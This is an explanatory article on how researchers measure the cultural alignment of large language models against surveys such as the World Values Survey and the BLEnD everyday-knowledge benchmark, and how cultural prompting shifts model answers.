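# Cultural alignment of large language models: how it is measured and how models are adapted

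## What cultural alignment means and how it is scored

Cultural alignment is how closely a large language model's answers match the values or knowledge of a given population, usually a country or a language community. Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train them on a very large body of text and then adjust them to answer questions and follow instructions. Since about 2023, researchers have compared these models with the populations of many countries, mostly using international surveys, and have tried to bring the models closer to the populations they represent badly.

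The question of cultural alignment arose from how developers build the models. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) reports that many of the main providers are American companies that train on predominantly English text and then employ American crowd workers to rate the answers. The last stage of training pushes the model toward the answers those raters preferred. People all over the world then use the model, which most studies have found leans toward Western values. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which users from some cultures lost trust in a culturally unaware chatbot and eventually stopped using it. Another worry is that people who draft emails with a model may end up expressing values that come from its training instead of their own.

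Researchers use "cultural alignment" for three different things. The first is the values a model expresses by default, when the prompt names no country or culture. The second is the model's ability to represent a particular culture under cultural prompting, where the prompt names that culture. The third is everyday knowledge, which is what people in a place commonly know about food, school, work, family, sport and holidays there. Much of this knowledge is seldom written down.

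A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, had native Arabic speakers rate six models' answers to 1,623 open-ended Arabic prompts on a scale from 1 to 5 and justify every score in writing. Google's Gemini 3.1 and Fanar 2.0, a model built for Arabic speakers, scored almost the same, at 3.84 and 3.83, but the raters gave different reasons for their low scores. For Gemini, 28 percent of those reasons concerned a secular or Western framing and 6 percent concerned scriptural or factual errors. For Fanar, the figures were 6 and 29 percent. A single score can therefore hide which problem a model has. Adding one sentence that told Gemini to answer from Arabic cultural norms raised its score to 4.57, so it could take the expected stance but did not do so by default. The prompts deliberately cover topics on which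 Arab and Western views clash, so these failure rates are weak evidence of how the models perform in ordinary use.

### Country and language as stand-ins for culture

To measure cultural alignment, researchers have to decide who belongs to a culture, and they nearly always use country or language as a stand-in. Adilazuarda and colleagues reviewed 90 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found none that explicitly defined culture; 37 used a geographical region, 35 a language and 17 both. In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) read the limitations sections of 57 papers and found that 28 percent reported that their stand-in was too coarse to capture variation within a group.

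The reasons for these choices are mostly practical. Surveys sample by country, and test sets are sorted by language. *CultureLLM* (2024), which trains models toward particular cultures, gives the second reason as part of its case for using language to separate cultures, but acknowledges that language is only part of culture.

Language is the weaker of the two stand-ins because a prompt in Portuguese might come from Portugal or Brazil, whose values differ markedly. Rystrøm and colleagues deliberately keep this ambiguity to see which population a model defaults to, but for other purposes it is a defect. *CULEMO* (2025), which tests how well models understand emotional reactions in different countries, compared prompts in the local language with and without the country's name. Adding the name raised the accuracy of GPT-4, a model since replaced, by 1 percent in Spanish and 21 percent in Hindi.

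Country labels leave out regional differences, minorities and disagreement within a country. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) makes this criticism of several well-known test sets, including BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) measured some of what these labels leave out. They compared the answers of ten recent commercial models with those of 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey, in 29 European countries and Israel, and gave each respondent an agreement score between 0 and 1. Swedes, the best-matched nationality, scored 0.09 higher on average than Bulgarians, the worst-matched. Protestants scored 0.05 higher than Muslims, and people comfortable with their household income scored almost 0.04 higher than people in difficulty. More educated respondents also tended to agree more closely with the models.

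Country still matters in these data. Wightman and colleagues reweighted the national samples so that all had roughly the same mix of education, income, religion and so on, and the differences between countries barely shrank. Country alone explained about as much of the variation between individuals as all 15 social characteristics together, and the two combined explained far more than either. But on a subset of questions about abstract personal values, country explained much less for most of the models. This fits an old dispute in survey research, which Wightman and colleagues summarize. Fischer and Schwartz (2011) hold that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Akaliyski and colleagues (2021) defend nations as powerful cultural units.

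### The human references

Most studies take their human answers from the World Values Survey (WVS), which has run since 1981. According to the WVS, its interviewers ask representative national samples a standardized set of questions about religion, family, work, politics, gender equality, tolerance of foreigners and other topics. The seventh wave, which recent studies use, ran from 2017 to 2022 and covers 97,220 people in 66 countries and territories, according to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*. Researchers often merge it with the European Values Study, which asks many of the same questions. An eighth wave began in January 2024.

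The World Values Survey (WVS) has two weaknesses as a benchmark for models. First, its questions and results have been public for decades, so models have probably been trained on them. Second, Wightman and colleagues point to Alemán and Woods (2016), who cautioned that the value scales built from the WVS do not support meaningful comparison outside advanced post-industrial democracies. Much of the interest in cultural alignment concerns countries outside that group.

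Some studies replace the survey's individual questions with a summary of it, a two-axis map by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (individual autonomy, tolerance and well-being). World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the general drift toward secular and self-expression values as an "emancipatory moral progression", but using the map doesn't require accepting that judgment.

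Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, used the map to score models. They rebuilt it from its ten survey items, which include happiness, trust in other people, the importance of God, national pride and the acceptability of abortion and homosexuality. To do this they used principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of answers along which people differ most. Each country is a point on the map, as is a model that answers the same ten items, and the straight-line distance between the two points measures the mismatch. The map is easy to read, but its axes capture only 39 percent of the variation in the ten items, so two populations can be close together on it and still disagree considerably.

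An alternative comes from the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who surveyed employees of IBM in many countries and published his first dimensions of national culture in 1980. There are now six, each on a scale of roughly 0 to 100, and Geert Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture* defines them as follows:

- Individualism: how far people feel independent, as opposed to being members of a larger whole.
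- Power distance: how far the less powerful accept and expect an unequal distribution of power.
- Masculinity: how far a society endorses the use of force and expects men to be tough.
- Uncertainty avoidance: anxiety and distrust in the face of the unknown, and the wish for fixed habits and rituals.
- Long-term orientation: the belief that the world is always changing and calls for preparation, as opposed to taking the past as a moral compass.
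- Indulgence: how far it is good to follow one's impulses, as opposed to doing one's duty.

Hofstede compared the resulting maps to rough climate maps and warned that there can be "quite a bit of within-country variation". His framework gives each country one number per dimension, and the Inglehart-Welzel map gives each country a single point, so neither can show disagreement within a country.

### Scoring a survey comparison

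Finer methods keep the full spread of human answers. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compares each answer a model gives with the shares of a country's WVS respondents who chose each option. For questions with ordered options, it uses the normalized Wasserstein distance. This distance is the smallest total movement, counted as share moved times steps moved, that would make the human shares match the model's answer. Dividing by the largest possible number of steps puts the result between 0 and 1.

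In an invented example, a survey asks a country's people whether grown children should take in their ageing parents. The options run from 1 ("strongly agree") to 4 ("strongly disagree"), and 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent of people choose them, in that order. If the model picks option 3, half the population has to move two steps to match it, 30 percent one step and 5 percent one step. The average move is 1.35 steps, and dividing by the largest possible move, three steps, gives 0.45. The table shows the result for every answer the model could give.

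| Model's answer | Share times steps | Normalized Wasserstein distance | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 1.00 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 1.35 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.50 + 0.60 + 0.15 = 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

The last column shows total variation, which Wedgwood and colleagues use for unordered questions. When a model gives a single answer, total variation is the share of people who chose a different one. Total variation and the Jensen-Shannon distance, another common measure, both ignore how far apart the options are. If everyone in a country strongly agreed, both measures would give the same score to a model that agreed and one that strongly disagreed. For this reason, *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) prefers the Wasserstein distance for ordered scales.

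Directional alignment is the distance between the model's default answer and the human answers, minus the distance after prompting. Suppose the default answer is option 3, and naming the country moves it to option 2. The distance falls from 0.45 to 0.25, so directional alignment is 0.20, which means the prompt moved the model closer to the human answers. If the prompt had moved the model to option 4 instead, the answer would have changed by just as much, but directional alignment would be −0.30. Wedgwood and colleagues therefore report the size of the shift separately.

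No single answer to this question can score below 0.25, because people disagree and any one answer is some distance from many of them. The lowest possible score also varies by country. If 90 percent of people choose option 1 and the rest choose option 2, a single answer can score as low as 0.03. If the population splits evenly between the two extremes, no answer can score below 0.50. A larger distance for one country than for another may therefore reflect a more divided public rather than a worse model. Directional alignment has a different limitation. A model whose default answer is already option 2 has no room to improve, so prompting can only leave its score at zero or make it worse.

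A model that gives a distribution of answers can get below the floor. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares the probability a model assigns to each option with the share of a country's respondents who chose it, and scores similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) does much the same with 1 minus the normalized Wasserstein distance. Rystrøm and colleagues ask the model to imagine surveying random people on a topic, count the share in favour, and check whether the topics rank in the same order as they do in the WVS. These rank correlations need careful interpretation because national publics resemble one another. Most correlations between the countries in that study lie between 0.7 and 0.95, so a model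 could correlate well with Denmark without having captured anything specific to Danish opinion.

### Pluralistic alignment

When people within a country disagree, it is not obvious what a well-aligned model should say. Pluralistic alignment is the aim of building AI that serves people with differing values instead of one averaged set of preferences. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual training on human ratings fits models to the average preference and treats the variation around it as noise. They define three forms a pluralistic model could take, and the question about ageing parents shows how much they differ.

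**Overton pluralism** means presenting every reasonable answer. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Here the model would explain why many people strongly agree, why others agree more mildly and why some disagree. Whether it must also cover "strongly disagree", which 5 percent chose, depends on where someone sets the threshold. Readers could easily conclude that opinion is evenly split, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has.

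**Steerable pluralism** means faithfully reflecting a perspective that the prompt specifies. If the prompt says to put duty to one's parents above everything else, the model should pick option 1. Cultural prompting is a harder special case because people in the named country still disagree, so both option 1 and option 2 could reasonably count as faithful. Broad labels also risk flattening, in which a model's answers lose differences between or within cultures.

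**Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as the population does. If asked a hundred times, the model would choose the four options about 50, 30, 15 and 5 times, and the distance between its answers and the country's would be close to zero. This suits a researcher simulating a survey. It suits an assistant less well when its behaviour has to be predictable, and it requires a target population, which a general-purpose chatbot does not obviously have.

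Research on countries has mostly studied steerable and distributional pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, found seven studies of steerable pluralism and ten of distributional pluralism that used countries or regions as the human reference, but none of Overton pluralism. They also warn that a model may reproduce a country's dominant norm and miss the disagreement within the country. For example, a model that always answers "strongly agree" to the question about parents gets the best distance that any single answer can get, even though half the country would not give that answer.

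A model can match a country's overall answers perfectly and still misrepresent groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani show this with a two-option example, and the same can happen in the example here. Suppose the rural half of the country answers 70, 20, 8 and 2 percent and the urban half 30, 40, 22 and 8, which average to the national shares. A model that gave the urban answers for the rural half and the rural answers for the urban half would be at distance zero from the country but 0.22 from each group.

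## What models answer to survey questions about values

### The early comparisons

In 2023 researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of 2,556 multiple-choice survey questions with the share of each country's respondents who chose each option. The WVS supplied 353 of the questions, and the rest came from the Pew Research Center's international opinion polls. For *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, the researchers asked one of Anthropic's models the questions in three ways.

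With the questions as written, the model's answers came closest to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. With the questions in Russian, the answers still resembled American opinion more than Russian opinion. Naming a country in the question brought the answers closer to that country's opinion than translation did, but it sometimes produced a stereotype. One question asks whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31 percent of Russians choose "morally unacceptable," and by default the model gave that answer a probability of 0.8 percent. Asked how someone from Russia would answer, the model gave it 73.9 percent, which is further from the Russian figure than the default was. It gave "morally acceptable" 0.5 percent, though 42.1 percent of Russians choose it.

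Tao and colleagues tested cultural prompting much more widely, on five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024. They first told each model to answer the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map as "an average human being". All five landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries on the map. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and farthest from Jordan, at 4.10. They then told the models to answer as an average person born and living in each of 107 countries and territories.

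| Model | Countries and territories that cultural prompting helped | Average distance before | Average distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 80.4% | 2.39 | 2.11 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 72.6% | 3.35 | 2.83 |
| GPT-4 | 77.6% | 2.69 | 1.65 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 81.3% | 2.71 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 71.0% | 2.42 | 1.57 |

With newer models, naming a country in the prompt did not help for a larger share of countries, but it brought the models' answers much closer to those of real people on average. The effect varied widely by country. For GPT-4o, naming Jordan cut the distance between the model's answers and those of the country's people from 4.10 to 0.36, while naming Finland raised it from 0.20 to 2.43.

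Other models of that generation instead gave similar answers for different countries. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave Hofstede's 24-question survey to five American and five Chinese models, which had to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries. The answers bunched near the middle of most scales. To allow for this, the researchers divided each country's distance from the average of all the countries by the model's distance from that country. A ratio below 1 means that the average would have been a better guess than the model's answer. Fifteen of the 20 countries fell below 1, and the United States had by far the highest ratio, at 1.99. The Chinese models also matched American values better than Chinese ones.

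### Four ways of naming a country

Developers have since replaced all these models. In 2026, Wedgwood and colleagues tested four newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model Qwen3-235B. They chose 101 WVS questions that aren't specific to one country and asked them in seven languages for 13 language-country pairs, such as Arabic and Egypt or Spanish and Mexico.

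Earlier researchers had named the country in different ways and treated the choice as a detail. Wedgwood and colleagues compared four framings. The first only translates the question. The second adds that the user comes from the country ("I am from Kenya"). The third tells the model to answer as if it came from there, and the fourth asks how someone from there would answer. The table gives the directional alignment for each framing, measured from the model's default answer in English. The last two columns cover only the fourth framing.

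| Model | Language only | User's country | Model plays a person | Model predicts a person | Distance left | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 | 0.270 | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.293 | 92.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.291 | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 | 0.283 | 96.3% |

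Translation alone barely changed the match, and for three of the models it made the match slightly worse. This agrees with Rystrøm and colleagues, who compared models with the WVS in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese and found no consistent link between how well a model handles a language and how well it matches the people who speak it.

Asking the model to predict a population's answers worked best for every model except Claude, which scored about the same however the prompt named the country. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, prediction did better than role-play in all 13 language-country pairs. The framings arguably test different things. A prediction draws on what the model has learned about a population. A user who says "I am from Kenya" hasn't asked the model to change its answer, so a small shift is not obviously a failure.

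Gemini leads narrowly, but the scores count only the questions a model answered, and Gemini gave no usable answer to 21 percent of the prediction questions. It refused most often in Arabic, and less often in Russian and Hindi. Its refusals removed some questions from the Arabic pairs, where it gained more than any other model, but they may also have removed the ones it would have got wrong.

Prompting helped most for countries that differ visibly from the English-speaking world, with large gains for Jordan, Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia. GPT-5.4 gained only 0.025 on the United States, 0.018 on Canada and 0.010 on Great Britain, and Qwen's answers moved further from those of all three countries. The default answers already match these countries fairly well, so the right adjustment is small and easy to overshoot.

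Results by topic follow a similar pattern. GPT-5.4 gained 0.187 on religion and science and 0.111 on work and economic fairness. Questions about trust in institutions, fair elections, corruption and the essentials of democracy stayed hard for most of the models. GPT-5.4 predicted much more institutional trust in India than Indians report and missed the unusually high trust that people in China report. It is common knowledge that Jordanians are more religious than Britons, but a model can't easily infer how much Indians trust their institutions from a general impression of the country.

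Wedgwood and colleagues tested three models made for a single language: Jais for Arabic, Airavata for Hindi and a YandexGPT model for Russian. None predicted answers in its own language as well as GPT-5.4 or Gemini did. This is weak evidence against regional training itself, because Jais and YandexGPT are small models with 8 billion parameters.

### How much of the remaining gap is disagreement

Even with the best framing, GPT-5.4's answers were 0.270 from the human ones. Part of that distance is unavoidable because people disagree with each other, so no single answer can match them all. Wedgwood and colleagues do not report this minimum distance, but a rough estimate is possible.

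*Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) sampled WVS respondents from 14 countries for a training experiment, who gave the most common answer to a question 50 percent of the time. If half of a country chooses the most popular option on a four-point scale, everyone else is at least one step away, so no single answer can score below 0.17. In the earlier example about ageing parents, the floor was 0.25. If most questions looked like these, disagreement among respondents would account for between 60 and 90 percent of GPT-5.4's remaining distance. This estimate is loose because ten-point scales can have lower floors, and a yes-or-no question that splits a country evenly has a floor of 0.50.

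The floor does not affect directional alignment, since it is part of the distance both before and after prompting, but it makes the proportional gains look smaller. GPT-5.4's distance fell from 0.343 to 0.270, about a fifth. If the floor averages 0.20, the part that a better answer could remove fell from 0.143 to 0.070, about half.

A way around the problem is to ask the model for the whole spread of answers. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash what share of a population would choose each option, using the ten map questions and 40 countries. When the prompt named no country, the models were on average 0.49 to 0.62 from the countries' latest positions. Naming the country reduced this to between 0.15 and 0.24. The average country lies 0.40 from the centre of the map, so a model that put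 every country at the centre would score about 0.40. (These distances use a different scale from those of Tao and colleagues.)

This is much better than the older models' results, though the change of method may explain part of the improvement. Errors ranged from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five places with the largest errors. All of these places have plenty of text online, so a shortage of training data is not an obvious explanation. Three of the four models also placed countries too far toward self-expression values.

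Because the map reduces a country to one point, a model could place it correctly and still be wrong about how much its people disagree. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) put WVS questions to ten mostly older models with six prompts each. They treated the 60 sets of answers as a small population and measured agreement by how well a single shared pattern explained them. The models agreed with one another more than people did in 10 of 12 topic areas for five ethnically diverse countries, and in 8 of 12 for five more homogeneous ones. On religion, the models' shared answer nearly always matched the human one, but they agreed on it more than people did. On happiness and well-being they agreed less than people did. Agreement among ten models is only indirect evidence of how much disagreement any one of them would predict within a country.

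### Whether the format decides the answer

Survey comparisons also assume that a model would give much the same answers if someone asked a little differently. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) call this assumption stability. They tested it, along with two others they call extrapolability and steerability, on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

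**Stability** means that alignment comes from the model and not from the wording of the test. Khan and colleagues took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, reversed the order of the options, and separately asked for the text of an option instead of its number. Neither change affects the meaning, but the average shift in the answers was often larger than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

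That benchmark is fairly easy to exceed. One step on a four-point scale is 0.33, so a model exceeds 0.114 if its answers move one step on about a third of the questions. But that is still a lot of answers to change because the options were reversed, and it is enough to make a ranking of the closest countries unreliable if the ranking is based on a single format.

A second stability test used job applications. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated the results. Asking the models for reasons before the rating had an effect of 0.770 on long-term orientation but only 0.015 on power distance. Changing the model's role from hiring manager to career coach or job applicant affected the results for three of Hofstede's six dimensions. These prompt changes are more substantial than reordering options, and people's judgments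 also shift when they have to justify them. Without human ratings of the same letters, it is hard to say whether the models were unusually unstable.

**Extrapolability** means that alignment with a culture on a few issues predicts alignment on others. Khan and colleagues had the models answer Hofstede's survey for 65 countries and sorted the countries into clusters using all six dimensions. They repeated the sorting with every smaller set of dimensions. With only one or two dimensions, the clusters matched the six-dimension clusters barely better than chance. The same was true of the human data, so the result is mainly a warning against using one or two of Hofstede's dimensions to infer the overall cultural profile of either a model or a country.

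**Steerability** means that a prompt can reliably make a model represent a particular culture. Khan and colleagues asked models to answer as a typical person from each of 15 countries and measured how far the answers were from the human ones. On average, the models were 6.14 times as far from the countries as the countries were from one another. Using software to optimize the prompt on half of the questions reduced the ratio to 1.94. They conclude that people from other countries represent a culture better than a prompted model does.

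The ratios compare unlike things, though. GlobalOpinionQA records only the share of each country that chose each option, so a country's position must be some kind of average, while a model picks one option. Averages lie close together because individual differences cancel out. In the example about ageing parents, the country's average is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a typical resident is about 0.30 away from it. If national averages have a standard deviation of 0.114, two countries are typically about 0.16 apart. A real resident of one country would then be about 0.34 from another country's average, which gives a ratio of 2.1 (0.34 / 0.16).

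By this rough calculation, an actual person would do no better than the 1.94 that the models reached with the optimized prompt, so that ratio is not evidence that steering failed. The 6.14 would put the models about 0.99 from the countries on a typical question, which is almost the full length of the scale. Averaging can't explain a distance that large, and a model could hardly reach it even by always picking the wrong extreme, because national averages are rarely at the ends of the scale. The figure is difficult to reconcile with the 0.114 and needs checking before anyone relies on it. A fairer test would compare predicted shares with real shares, or single answers with those of individual people.

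Khan and colleagues' last experiment revisits a well-known finding by Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who made GPT-4o choose between outcomes such as saving lives in one country or another and reported that it valued lives differently by nationality. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o for similar preferences among 11 countries. It ranked some countries above others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale with that option in the middle.

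The forced choices may still reveal a real tendency that could matter when a system has to choose, but they don't show that the model would state such a preference if it could decline. The two studies also differ in their calculations, as Khan and colleagues average the ratings, while Mazeika and colleagues fit a mathematical model of utility.

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they, too, ran a limited set of experiments, that the three assumptions may hold in particular circumstances, and that their results do not make survey evaluations fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers register their designs in advance and try to disprove their own findings.

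### Survey questions and requests for advice

People are more likely to ask a chatbot for advice about a family problem than to ask it to rate how justifiable divorce is from 1 to 10. Pourdavood (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 both ways in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, whose title refers to the written principles that Anthropic uses to train its models. The study presented the same 55 WVS topics as survey questions and as requests for advice. For example, the question of whether homosexuality is justifiable became a request from a parent whose 19-year-old son has just said he is gay and whose relatives disagree about how to respond. A second copy of Claude then placed each piece of advice on the survey's scale.

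In the survey format, Claude's answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands and New Zealand. The United States came 14th. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's position lay outside the range of the 90 national averages. Pourdavood describes this as a position that no human population holds, but the comparison is again between one answer and national averages. Claude rated homosexuality 10 out of 10, and the highest national average was 9.02, which means many people in that country must also have answered 9 or 10. Pourdavood also chose the questions on which countries differ most, which makes extreme positions more likely.

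Pourdavood reports that the two formats show the same values, but the paper does not compare them question by question, so how closely they agree is unknown. They differ in at least one way. Claude often chose the end of a scale in the survey, whereas the copy of Claude that coded the advice never gave a score above 9 on a ten-point scale. Either the advice was more moderate or the coder avoided extremes. A human coder agreed closely with Claude's coding on a sample of 40 responses. However, each topic had only one advice prompt, and another wording might have drawn a different reply.

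In the advice format, Claude laid out several perspectives and leaned toward one in 61 percent of replies, and gave a clear recommendation in 30 percent. On questions about gender and family, it gave a clear recommendation in 80 percent. It explicitly deferred to the user's culture or personal values in only 3.5 percent of replies.

Adding "I'm writing to you from" and a country name barely changed the substance of the answers. Across 545 combinations of question and country, the coded position changed in 25 percent, and 60 percent of those changes were toward the named country's values. Wedgwood and colleagues also found a small effect when they told Claude the user's country. Nobody asked Claude to represent Egyptian or Nigerian opinion, so these results don't show that it can't. A parent in Egypt who is unsure whether to support a gay son may not share the majority view, and whether the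 advice should change with the country is a moral question that survey data can't settle.

Pourdavood tested only Anthropic's models and cannot separate the effect of the constitution from that of the rest of Claude's training. The OpenAI models that Tao and colleagues tested also lean toward self-expression values, so the constitution is unlikely to be the only cause of Claude's lean.

### What survey answers can and cannot show

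Survey answers can show which publics a model resembles when it has to take a position. A single ranking is fragile, as Khan and colleagues showed, but a lean that appears across several companies' models, question sets and formats is less likely to be an accident of wording. Surveys can also show how well a model predicts a country's answers, which is useful for simulating polls. However, good predictions reveal little about the values the model will express when a user hasn't asked for a prediction.

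A model might also match a survey well because it memorized the published results, but Daryani and colleagues offer some evidence against this. They also asked the models about earlier survey years, whose results are just as public. In ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models reproduced only 45 to 68 percent of the change. When the prompt gave no year, the models' answers about a country best matched a survey 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one, and adding the latest year to the prompt hardly helped. A model that had memorized the published results should have done better. The models seem to have learned a general, slightly dated impression of each country.

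The largest uncertainty is whether a model's survey answers reflect how it behaves. Tao and colleagues point out that people's answers to the WVS correlate with what they do, but that researchers cannot assume the same of a language model. Pourdavood's two formats could have tested this directly on 55 topics, and comparing them question by question would be a good first step.

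## What models know about daily life and how they answer freely

Surveys measure opinions, but people also expect a chatbot to know about everyday life where they live. Little of this knowledge is written down, so a model trained on web text may never have learned it.

### How BLEnD works

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests this everyday knowledge for 16 countries and regions in 13 languages. The researchers asked at least two native annotators per place to write 10 to 15 questions in each of six categories: food, sports, family, education, work, and holidays and leisure. The annotators had to avoid yes-or-no questions and stereotyped topics, such as who looks after the children. The researchers then removed duplicates and any question that made sense in only one place.

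That left 500 templates, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?", and the researchers replaced "your country" with the name of each place. Native speakers translated the questions for every place except the United States and the United Kingdom. This produced 15,000 short-answer questions, with 500 in English for each of the 16 places and another 500 in the local language for each of the 14 translated places.

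Other native speakers, nearly all of whom had spent more than half their lives in the place, then answered the questions without search engines or chatbots. Each could give up to three short answers. When someone didn't know, the researchers looked for another response, and they normally stopped at five valid responses per question. Finally, reviewers from each place removed answers from people who had misunderstood the question, merged variants such as "sleep" and "go to bed", and counted how many people gave each answer.

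One question is what street food people from Ethiopia like to eat. The answer key's two entries are chips, with four votes, and qollo, a roasted grain snack, with two.

In the short-answer form, a model must give one answer in English or Amharic. The response is correct if it contains any answer in the key, even if few people gave it, so "chips" and "qollo" both count. Software reduces words to their base forms before comparing them, but "French fries" would still be marked wrong unless the annotators had listed it as a variant, and so would injera, the flatbread a foreigner might think of first. Each model answers every question twice, once directly and once as a local person explaining the culture to a foreigner, and its score is the average percentage of correct answers.

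The multiple-choice form exists only in English. The correct option is the answer with the most votes, here chips. The three wrong options are normally answers that at least two people in another place gave to the same question. GPT-4 removes any that overlap with an Ethiopian answer, which would probably exclude Britain's "fish and chips". An item built this way could list chips, doner kebab (from Azerbaijan's answers), hot dogs (from the United States) and tacos (from Mexico).

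A model could get this item right without knowing anything about Ethiopian street food, by recognizing that tacos are Mexican, hot dogs American and doner kebab Turkish or Azerbaijani, and choosing the remaining option. The multiple-choice set also leaves out questions for which a country's annotators gave no typical answer. For both reasons, models score much higher on the multiple-choice questions than on the short-answer ones.

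### What the 2024 models knew

Myung and colleagues tested 16 models, all since replaced by their developers. On short answers in the local language, the models averaged 79.22 percent for the United States, 69.08 percent for Spain, 50.78 percent for Iran, 21.18 percent for Northern Nigeria and 12.18 percent for Ethiopia. They did worse on food and holidays than on work and education.

A shared language did not guarantee similar scores, which illustrates the problem with using language as a stand-in for culture. GPT-4, the best model overall, scored 80.95 percent on questions about South Korea and 49.32 percent on questions about North Korea, though both sets were in Korean. Many of its wrong answers about North Korea described life in the South, and some used words that only South Koreans use.

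The language of the question also mattered, as GPT-4's short-answer scores show:

| Place and local language | In the local language | In English |
|---|---|---|
| Spain (Spanish) | 79.0% | 67.9% |
| South Korea (Korean) | 81.0% | 69.7% |
| Iran (Persian) | 73.0% | 65.5% |
| Azerbaijan (Azerbaijani) | 62.1% | 64.6% |
| Assam, India (Assamese) | 49.1% | 54.1% |
| Northern Nigeria (Hausa) | 45.9% | 37.7% |
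| Ethiopia (Amharic) | 25.9% | 46.0% |

Across the 16 models, the local language generally worked better than English where developers have plenty of text in it and worse where they have little, though GPT-4's results for Hausa are an exception. The Ethiopian scores suggest that GPT-4 had a good deal of relevant knowledge that it could not use in Amharic, so the average of 12.18 percent reflects poor Amharic as well as limited knowledge of Ethiopia. The advantage of Spanish or Korean may partly come from the scoring, because annotators wrote their answers in the local language and translated them afterwards, and a model answering in English has to match their translation.

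Myung and colleagues also had people examine 120 GPT-4 answers for each place that the software had marked wrong. They judged 48 percent of the answers about Ethiopia stereotypical, compared with 22 percent for West Java and under 1 percent for the United States. Most of the questions that drew stereotypes were about food or festivals, and GPT-4 answered them with something traditional whether or not it fitted the question. For West Java, it kept answering food questions with seblak, a famous local dish. It also made things up, including a basketball star for Azerbaijan.

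### How far to trust the answer key

Eight of the 16 places, including Ethiopia, Assam and both Koreas, had five respondents each, who answered every question. All five Ethiopians were men, which could matter for questions about cooking or family life, and all five people from West Java were under 30. Three of the five North Koreans had spent less than half their lives in North Korea. The other eight places had between 40 and 119 respondents each, but still only about five per question.

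The annotators often disagreed. On average, the most popular answer to a question got 3.16 votes out of five. But disagreement does not explain why models did so badly on Ethiopia, where the average was 3.09, close to the 3.18 for the United States.

Some answer keys also accept more answers than others. The American key accepts an average of 4.38 answers per question and the Ethiopian key only 2.55, so a model has more ways to be right about the United States. This can't be the main cause of the gap either, because GPT-4 scored 81 percent on South Korea, whose key accepts only 2.83 answers per question, and 49 percent on Assam, whose key accepts 4.65.

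String matching is a bigger source of error. When people reviewed samples of the answers that the software had rejected, they gave full credit to those that applied to the general population and half credit to those that applied only in some contexts. GPT-4's rejected answers earned 82.5 percent of the available credit for the United Kingdom and 27.9 percent for Ethiopia. If those samples are typical, GPT-4's true score would be about 97 percent for the United Kingdom instead of 83, and about 47 percent for Ethiopia in Amharic instead of 26. This correction would narrow the gap between the two countries only from 57 points to about 50.

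### Newer models and new places

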